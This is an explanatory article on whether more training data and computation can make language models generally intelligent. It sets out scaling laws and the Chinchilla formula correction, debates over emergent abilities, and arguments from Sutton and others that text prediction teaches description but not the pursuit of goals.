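# Can more training data make language models generally intelligent? The scaling view and the objection that prediction does not teach purpose

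## What language models are trained to do, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computation. Some researchers expect this approach to lead to general intelligence, meaning competence at roughly the full range of tasks people can do. Others think it cannot, because they believe that learning to predict what people write teaches a program how people describe the world but not how to get things done in it.

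### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each. The predictions come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

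To see how, suppose the training text contains the sentence "The dog chased the postman", and the model has everything up to the last word. Say it gives "cat" a probability of 0.50, "ball" 0.25 and "postman" 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over everything else. The loss on this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. Had the next word been "cat", the loss would have been 0.69. A model that was certain of the right word would have a loss of zero. The training procedure averages this figure over all T predictions in a batch of text,

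loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(next token | all the tokens before it),

and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. In the same context, "postman" will now get a little more than 0.10. The procedure repeats this across trillions of tokens.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next word, not on whether the sentence is true or what its writer hoped to gain by it. The model's guesses also don't affect the text it sees next. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training procedure discards each guess and continues with the real text, a practice called teacher forcing.

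Predicting the next word well takes knowledge. Knowing that roses, dahlias, and peonies are flowers helps in completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" requires some literary history. Jurafsky and Martin argue that models learn an enormous amount from repeated prediction alone, and the dispute is about what kind of knowledge this is.

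After training, a language model's weights stay fixed. It writes by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. A user can still improve its performance by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this changes only the input. Because the drawing is partly random, two attempts at the same task can have different results, so researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves 30 of 100 problems on its first try, and 70 at least once in 50 tries, has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@50 of 70%.

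### From base model to agent

The stage just described is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Pretraining makes up most of the training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. The base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything after it took about nine days.

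A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, since answers often follow questions on the web, but it may also produce another question. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same loss but uses a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. In the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), only the assistant's side of each record, about 61% of the tokens, counts towards the loss. The user's words and the results from tools serve only as context, so this stage trains the model to write responses but not to predict what users or tools will send back.

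In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs instead of learning from fixed text. A reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the objective as maximising E[R(x)], the expected reward R over outputs x that the model generates. The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. There is a separate dispute about how much RL adds to a model's abilities beyond making existing ones more reliable.

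*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole sequence for a model with 375 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, some of it machine-generated, then continued training it on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next, they made five copies and used RL to train each in a different domain, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each domain, the model acted in an environment (a sandboxed computer, a search engine, a simulated user) and a verifier scored the outcome. Finally, they merged the five copies into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. Other developers order these steps differently. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tunes its specialist models before applying RL.

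Developers add extra material between pretraining and RL, a stage they call mid-training, which makes the term "base model" less precise than it sounds. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that ordinary pretraining data includes almost no records of agents at work, and adds a small share of them at this stage, along with software repositories and build logs. The K2 team does something similar, and Ettinger and colleagues add instructions and written-out reasoning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is no longer just what people happened to write, so a recent base model is poor evidence of what ordinary human writing teaches by itself.

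In the last step, developers can build the model into an agent by placing it in a loop of ordinary software, often called scaffolding, which passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the results back as new text. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 developers were judging their leading models mainly on long agent tasks, and much less on answering questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone. An agent's abilities are therefore weak evidence for what more text can do until someone has worked out which stage they came from.

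### Description and purpose

A description is an account of how things are or what people say about them. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is a description, and so is a complete manual for landing an aircraft. Purposive competence is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome by acting, noticing the result and correcting course. A pilot uses this ability when he sees that the plane has drifted left of the runway and steers right. A manual lacks this ability even if it lists every correction that pilots make.

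The idea of explaining purpose through feedback goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls behaviour purposeful when one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a goal, but a roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock has none either, because its hands are not moving towards an end state, even though it runs in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose.

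Negative feedback guides the torpedo. The remaining error, the difference between where it is and where it should be, controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, though not continuously. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement on the way. Feedback can also go wrong, as when a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, overshoots, and keeps correcting too far until the water spills.

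In this scheme, prediction is a refinement of purpose. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast an enemy aircraft's position at the moment a shell arrived. In both cases the forecast guides an action, and the result of the action shows whether the forecast was good. A language model in pretraining also makes predictions, but they don't guide any action toward a goal.

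John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". People who measure intelligence by the range of questions a system can answer will rate a base model highly, but those who accept McCarthy's definition will first want to know what the model has achieved. When asked whether intelligence had a solid definition that does not depend on comparison with humans, McCarthy answered "Not yet".

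Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes McCarthy's definition as a test that language models fail. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he rejects the suggestion that next-token prediction could count as a goal, saying "It doesn't change the world." He says a language model can predict what a person would say, but that this is different from predicting what will happen. An essay Sutton wrote in 2016 complicates his position. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, he asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve something, and proposes that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that standard, whether a language model has a goal could depend on the task and the observer.

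Description and purpose are also harder to separate in the training data than in the definitions, because people write to get things done. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) grants that a language model is not trained to act, or to reach any goal beyond predicting the next word. But predicting how a document continues can require inferring what its author believes and wants, and Andreas argues that models do this to some extent. A model might therefore learn a good deal about how goals lead to actions without pursuing any goal of its own.

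### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue over whether "more data" will produce general intelligence are often arguing about different claims:

- **Pretraining data alone is enough.** Train a model to predict a large enough body of text, stop there, and the result is generally intelligent.
- **Scale is enough, given a good training objective.** This is the scaling hypothesis: simple learning methods become generally intelligent with enough data and computation. The objective may be prediction, reward or a mixture.
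- **No amount of prediction is enough.** However low the loss falls, a system that has only predicted text will lack purposive competence.

The claim that pretraining data is enough contradicts the claim that no amount of prediction is enough. The scaling hypothesis is compatible with either, depending on whether next-token prediction counts as a good objective. Sutton, for example, thinks language models are a dead end, but he also expects the winning methods to be those that make the most of computation, provided they learn from experience. Patel, arguing the other side, disagrees with him about where to start. He suggests that text gives a model a reasonable starting point, good enough to get some answers right, and that learning from experience can build on it, but he does not say that text is sufficient.

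Given this distinction, if an agent trained by RL completes a week's work unaided, that supports the scaling hypothesis but doesn't show whether prediction alone could have produced the same result. Developers add later training stages, but this doesn't show that prediction is insufficient, since they might do so because it is cheaper than pretraining for longer. The claims about sufficiency set no limit on what counts as "enough", so a model's failure today counts against them only if it persists as models grow.

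The answer therefore depends on narrower questions. Does the predictable fall in loss with scale also bring wider abilities? Can a system that has only observed the world learn what would happen if it intervened? Can language models predict the effects of their own actions, and do they act better when they can? How well do current agents pursue the goals that people give them, and how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning? Practical limits also matter, since the supply of human writing is finite and a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Nobody can yet fully interpret what these networks have learned, so it is unclear how much of this anyone can settle from behaviour alone.

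## The case that more data and computation lead to general intelligence

The argument for scaling starts from the finding that a language model's loss falls when developers make the model bigger and train it on more text. The loss falls so regularly that researchers can estimate it for a large model from a series of small ones. The conclusion that scaling leads to general intelligence depends on two further claims. The first is that a model with a low enough loss must have learned a large part of what people can do. The second is that people can afford enough scaling to reach that loss.

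### How loss falls with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Loss followed a power law in model size, data and computation: multiplying one of them by a fixed factor also multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, as long as the other two were plentiful. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The gains shrank if model size grew while data stayed fixed, or the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any added computation should go to bigger models, and wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data."

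Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this advice undervalued data. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule. Training normally takes smaller steps as it nears its end, but Kaplan's team had used a schedule of the same length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was and hid how much a longer run gains. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam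 in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

They also fitted a formula to their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the curve to their results and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

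These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the printed formula did not fit them. One cause was rounding the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The printed constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a ratio of about 20.

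With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size has the following loss:

| Part of the loss | 1.4 trillion tokens | 14 trillion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (unpredictability of text) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α (limited size) | 0.0815 | 0.0815 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β (limited data) | 0.0752 | 0.0324 | 0 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9311 | 1.8987 |

Ten times the data cuts the data term by more than half but lowers the total by only about 2%. It also costs about ten times as much, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) chance the model gives to the token that really comes next rises from 13.9% to 14.5%. The size term shrinks only if the model grows, and E never shrinks. If the model also becomes ten times bigger, the loss drops to 1.886. (The constants as first printed give 1.94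 and 1.86 for the first two columns.)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's recommended split of a compute budget between model size and training data is robust, which gives some reason to trust the formula beyond the training runs it was based on.

According to that re-check, this is because α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Forecasting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's own data well, but that its forecasts get worse as the gap in computation between the small runs and the predicted run widens. The floor, E, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about as large as the whole data term at 14 trillion tokens.

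### Why a good predictor might need real skills

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains why a model cannot keep lowering its loss for long by memorising. If it could, a falling loss would be of little interest. The essay was written after OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that was capable of in-context learning although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

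Branwen pictures a large network as many smaller candidate models, each of which could account for part of the data. The candidates that memorise or rely on superficial features are the easiest to learn, so they dominate early in training. If the data is limited or all of one kind, they still dominate when training ends, and the network has a low loss but little real skill.

The more data a model is trained on, the more space it needs to memorise the answers. For example, there are a million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 999, and a trillion ways to add two numbers below a million, so a table of answers has to keep growing while the rule for carrying digits stays the same size. Branwen grants that the table takes less space at first, and guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general procedure would take. But the internet contains far more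 arithmetic than that, so at some point, perhaps suddenly, calculating the sums becomes the most compact way to predict them. Branwen thinks that, for the same reason, a model that sees thousands of slightly different tasks does better by learning how to pick up a task than by learning each one separately. This would explain why GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt.

His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of network. Game-playing agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. This fits the argument, although these agents learned by acting rather than from text.

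Branwen then asks what a model still has to learn after the easy patterns, and measures progress in bits per character, a different unit from the loss per token above. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Using the frequency of letters lowers this to about 5, and using the words and punctuation of English lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7, by the estimate he uses. Each further gain is tiny on average, because the remaining errors are rare. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. Later gains come from correcting mistakes such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or treating a dead character as alive. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a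 bit require most of what people call intelligence, and that a model which predicted text as well as a person could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

He calls the argument logically impeccable but says it never convinced him, because it shows only that an extremely good predictor would be intelligent, not that anyone could build one. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists, or a network too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because the gains continued on the predicted curve.

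Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument, telling Patel in March 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. People write what they write because of what they think, feel and know, and because of what has happened to them, so a model can compress the statistics of their writing only by representing those causes. Sutskever used this to answer the objection that an imitator can never surpass the people it imitates. If a model has learned how traits produce behaviour, one can ask it what a person with far more insight than anyone alive would do, and it may be able to extrapolate. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of ordinary people.

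The weak point of this argument is the word "understand". In a talk that year, published by Stanford eCorner (2023), Sutskever treated accurate prediction as the way to test understanding. Anyone who accepts that test has little left to dispute, but a critic who means something more by understanding will want to see the model do something besides predict. The argument also depends on Branwen's, because a model has to represent the causes of a text only where no shortcut predicts the text equally well.

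### What has to grow besides data

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the researchers behind Kaplan's scaling laws, holds a broader version of the view. He calls it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and dates it to a document he wrote in 2017. In February 2026 he restated it in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new methods matter very little, he said, and only a few things matter much. He listed seven:

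1. the amount of raw computation
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling
6. normalisation of the numbers inside the network
7. conditioning, which, like normalisation, keeps the calculation stable as it grows

Two of the seven concern data. Amodei named next-token prediction and reinforcement learning (RL) towards a goal as two objectives that scale, and said Anthropic sees the same kind of steady improvement from both. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL comparable to the ones for pretraining, and Amodei gave no figures.

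Amodei said the first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds of writing. He said models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects RL to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to a wide range of tasks. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His main remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

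None of these advocates believes that data alone is enough. Branwen called text prediction "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined it as one component of a system that would also learn from images, video and reward. Sutskever said in the same 2023 interview that the existing approach would go very far but was probably not the form general intelligence would take. By late 2025 he was calling his new firm an "age of research company". In a well-known forecast of general intelligence by 2027, Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolates from growth in computation, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent.

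The data-only claim also conflicts with the scaling law, under which a model with 70 billion parameters would stop at a loss of about 1.90 even with unlimited text, 0.08 above the floor. The advocates do agree that a model that predicted human writing perfectly would have most human abilities. This leaves open whether pretraining could ever come close to perfect prediction, which depends partly on the supply of text.

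### Whether lower loss means more ability

Early on, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether continued improvement in loss leads to better performance on language tasks. They compared loss to total economic growth, which is smooth but does not show which technologies produced it.

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) turned this worry into an objection in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost accepts that loss will keep falling, perhaps all the way to the floor, and that a model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of human abilities, but disagrees about how quickly those abilities will arrive. If most of them depend on the last small reduction in loss before the floor, a tenfold increase in scale could leave a model not noticeably smarter. nost agrees with Branwen that the last bits are the deepest, but argues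 that this weakens his case because they also take the longest to learn.

nost argued that the evidence from GPT-3 was weaker than it looked. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller whose developers had fine-tuned it for each task. And when a bigger model does better on a prompt, it may have become better at the task or merely better at guessing which task the prompt is asking for. nost predicted that future models would be useful but not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and soon afterwards withdrew full support for parts of the essay. The prediction has aged badly. By February 2026, according to Amodei, models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic.

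That doesn't settle how much of the gain came from lower loss. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. That is at most about 170 times as many as Chinchilla used. If 170 times the computation is divided between model size and data as Hoffmann recommends, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.88, down from 1.97. So either a difference of less than 0.1 improves ability a great deal, as Branwen would expect, or much of newer models' ability comes from better data, better algorithms and reinforcement learning. The formula can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it describes how loss changes with model size and amount of data when everything else is held constant.

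**Emergent abilities.** In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well. Researchers called these emergent abilities, and they seemed to imply that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do from the performance of smaller ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could be a mirage. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes a smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score climbs from about 11% to 35% to 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises evenly with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark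 records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

This explains some of the jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with continuous measures such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point. They proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

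Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to do addition from different random starting points and tested whether what they had learned carried over to numbers of other lengths. The results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. This supports Branwen's guess that a model can switch abruptly from one way of solving a problem to another, but it also shows that models trained in the same way can differ in whether they make the switch. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth away some jumps in ability but not others.

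Since then, the debate has shifted from whether abilities appear suddenly to whether anyone can forecast them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

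The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, using a conversational question-answering test. Models trained on one corpus looked better when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code. The same test of common sense showed a clean trend in one project but an up-and-down curve in another, which had offered fewer answer choices. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the experiments themselves. One yes-or-no reading test seemed to have no trend in a set of models between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

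Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got better results by predicting benchmark accuracy directly from training computation, without using loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They fitted the curve −log Q = A/C^α to smaller runs, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. When they used the curve to predict accuracy on runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a science quiz and 5.6 points on school mathematics problems.

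There are limits to what this shows. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so their method can extend a curve that has already started to rise but cannot be used to predict when a flat curve will start to rise. They also extrapolated by only a factor of 6.7. By comparison, they note that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's average result on a coding test from models with a thousandth of the computation, though individual problems did not always improve steadily. Finally, they chose a formula in which accuracy approaches 100% as computation grows without limit. Because they assumed this from the start, the good fit is not evidence that scale would eventually solve every task.

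*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the single formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. If using the losses on individual tokens improves forecasts, then the average loss, the quantity in Hoffmann's law, must leave out information about what a model can do.

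*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability, provided the training data stays the same. Models that predicted text equally well had the same abilities even when they differed in size, architecture and the way they split text into tokens. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar methods can shift scores a good deal with no change in pretraining, which further weakens the link between loss and ability.

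Lower loss tends to bring more ability. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The tendency is much less reliable for any single task than for the average, and it is strongest when the training data stays fixed, which rarely happens between generations of commercial models. The evidence for it also comes from short tasks. The 12 benchmarks used at Apple require a model to choose an answer, recall a fact, solve a short problem or write a short program, but none requires it to act, see the result and try something else.

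## The case that predicting text yields descriptions and no ability to pursue goals

Several critics think a model cannot learn from text how to act, see the result and try again, however low its loss falls. Their arguments lead to two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is that a language model cannot achieve goals, which an experiment could refute. The other is that it has no goals of its own, which could be true even of a very capable system, just as a homing torpedo reaches its target without wanting anything.

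### Goals and ground truth

Sutton made his case to Patel in September 2025. He was talking, not writing a proof, but the argument can be set out in steps:

1. A system is intelligent only if it can achieve goals.
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction has no influence on which tokens arrive.
3. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say or do, so there is nothing against which to check what the model has learned.
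4. Learning what will happen would provide another check, since one can wait and see. But a language model learns what a person would say, which is different.
5. Therefore, a language model imitates people who have goals and know about the world, and has neither goals nor such knowledge itself.

Sutton contrasts this with an agent that receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards as it acts. Its knowledge consists of claims about that stream, such as what will follow a given action, so it can test them by watching what comes next. The reward can come much later. A chess player wants to win, but learns from individual moves by keeping a running estimate of the chance of winning. Capturing a piece raises the estimate, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. A separate part of the agent, the transition model, learns what each action leads to. It learns from everything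 the agent senses, of which the reward is only a small part.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that prediction is not a goal. If predicting well counted as a goal, pretraining would supply plenty of ground truth, since the real next token is the right answer at every step. Sutton replies that this check is missing in normal use, because nobody gives a working model the correct next word. He also regards the next token as the model's action, not the world's response. This describes a chat model better than a base model. A base model learns to predict both sides of written conversations, whereas instruction tuning often trains a model to predict only the assistant's side. Still, the base model never makes a remark itself and waits for the reply.

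Patel objected that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said this was not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would be neither surprised nor changed if something else happened. Patel replied that models do change course within a context. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, identify it as wrong and start again. Sutton repeated his claim without discussing the example.

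The example shows that a model can adjust while its weights stay fixed. But the model is reacting to its own reasoning, not to anything that happened in the world. Models that reason at such length have also usually been trained with RL, so the example is weak evidence about prediction alone. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the code would be a better example. Sutton could still object that the model loses what it learned when the context ends, which is part of his separate argument for continual learning.

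Some readers of the interview objected instead that a system's goal need not be its own. A servant can be intelligent while pursuing only an employer's aims, and bacteria seek food without being intelligent. McCarthy's definition, which Sutton relies on, refers to the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose. If the user can supply the goal in a prompt, what matters is how well the model achieves it. This objection answers the complaint that a language model has no goal, but not the complaint about learning, because pretraining never compares the results of the model's actions with anybody's goal.

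The two men also disagree about what a theory of intelligence should explain. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer". Patel wanted to know what enables people, unlike squirrels, to go to the moon or build semiconductors. A system that knows a great deal of science but has never had to find its own food looks impressive by Patel's standard but seems to have made little progress by Sutton's.

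### Watching and making things happen

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that prediction cannot lead to an understanding of cause. Their two-page letter replies to Yildirim and Paul, who suggested that success at predicting tokens might give a model some knowledge of the world.

1. Knowing the world includes knowing what makes a difference, that is, what would bring something about or change it.
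2. Predicting what comes next does not require this knowledge.
3. No amount of prediction, from any number of observations, can give a system the idea of making something happen.
4. All a language model does is predict.
5. Therefore, a language model does not know the world.

Suppose someone sees coloured light on a wall change from green to yellow to red, then repeat. They can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the colours.

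This example supports the second premise, that one can predict a pattern without understanding its cause. It doesn't establish the third premise, that more observation would never help, and the conclusion depends on that premise. If the same person saw the colours vanish during a power cut, or read an electrician's report about replacing the traffic light's timer, they would have some evidence about what produces the pattern without having touched anything. Text is full of reports like the electrician's. Experiments on passive learners can test whether such evidence can be enough, but the letter includes no such experiment.

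Goddu and colleagues say developmental psychology suggests that people acquire the concept of cause from experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. Including other people's actions weakens the case, because watching someone act is still observation. One possible answer is that children have to act before they can learn much by watching. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes research on three-month-old infants, who cannot yet grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants recognised the same actions when an experimenter wearing similar mittens performed them. This is evidence that acting helps infants understand what they see, but not that every system must act to learn.

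Goddu and colleagues also make an argument in the letter that doesn't depend on how a model learns. They argue that language models are tools, like the maps people use to find their way and the abacuses they use to calculate. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, saying that a model knows things requires three leaps of faith: that a model of something can become the thing it models, that detecting statistical patterns can be a way of acquiring causal knowledge, and that a language model is an agent at all.

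The comparison with a map is less useful for deciding what a tool can achieve. A paper map does nothing when a driver misses a turn, but a satellite navigation system works out a new route. That route gets the driver home even if, as Goddu and colleagues could reasonably say, the device still doesn't know the way. Being a tool therefore doesn't rule out competence at pursuing a goal.

### Predictions that an organism can act on

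Another argument comes from active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. According to the theory, the brain contains a model that predicts sensations. When a sensation differs from the prediction, the brain can reduce the error by revising its model, or the organism can reduce it by acting so that the sensation matches the prediction.

Di Paolo and colleagues illustrate this with body temperature. The theory treats a temperature of about 37°C as a prediction built into the human body. If someone gets cold, the prediction stays the same, and the person shivers or asks for a blanket to warm up. People also act to get better information, for example by turning to see where a noise came from. They give more weight to errors from signals they consider reliable, so a doubtful signal has little effect on what they learn.

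A language model in pretraining also reduces prediction error, but only by revising its model, since it cannot change the text to fit its predictions. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, think this difference matters a great deal. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To stay alive, an organism has to control what its actions do to its sensations.
2. It therefore learns a model of what follows from its own actions, and puts that model to the test whenever it acts.
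3. Such testing is essential to genuine understanding.
4. Generative AI learns its models passively, without this kind of testing.
5. Therefore, it lacks what genuine understanding requires.

The word "essential" makes the argument much stronger than a description of how animals happen to learn. Birds fly by flapping, but flapping isn't essential to flight. Pezzulo and colleagues need to show that no other kind of training could produce an equally good model. Three of the five seem less sure of this in a later essay, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), which allows that with large and diverse enough datasets, "agency may be unnecessary", because the data could already cover every relevant contingency. A system might then learn a good model of the world regardless of how people had collected the data.

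They then give reasons to doubt this. A system that learns only from human data may never get beyond what people know and can express, because it cannot run an experiment that nobody has tried. An agent that chooses its own inputs can look for evidence that would settle a question, such as which of two events causes the other. Training in tidy conditions may also leave a system unable to cope with a noisy, ambiguous world, so people might have to redesign homes, roads and factories to suit it.

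The essay doesn't require a physical body for interactive learning, either. One of its examples is a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps by tracking athletes' results. The essay therefore argues more for learning through interaction, which software can do, than against software. Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that current language models truly understand, but they take no position on whether the models are cognitive systems and say that near-future designs might change the answer. Their group includes Andy Clark, one of the five people who made the original argument. *Predictive Minds* (2023) goes further and suggests that language models might develop into something like active inference agents.

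### Language as something people do

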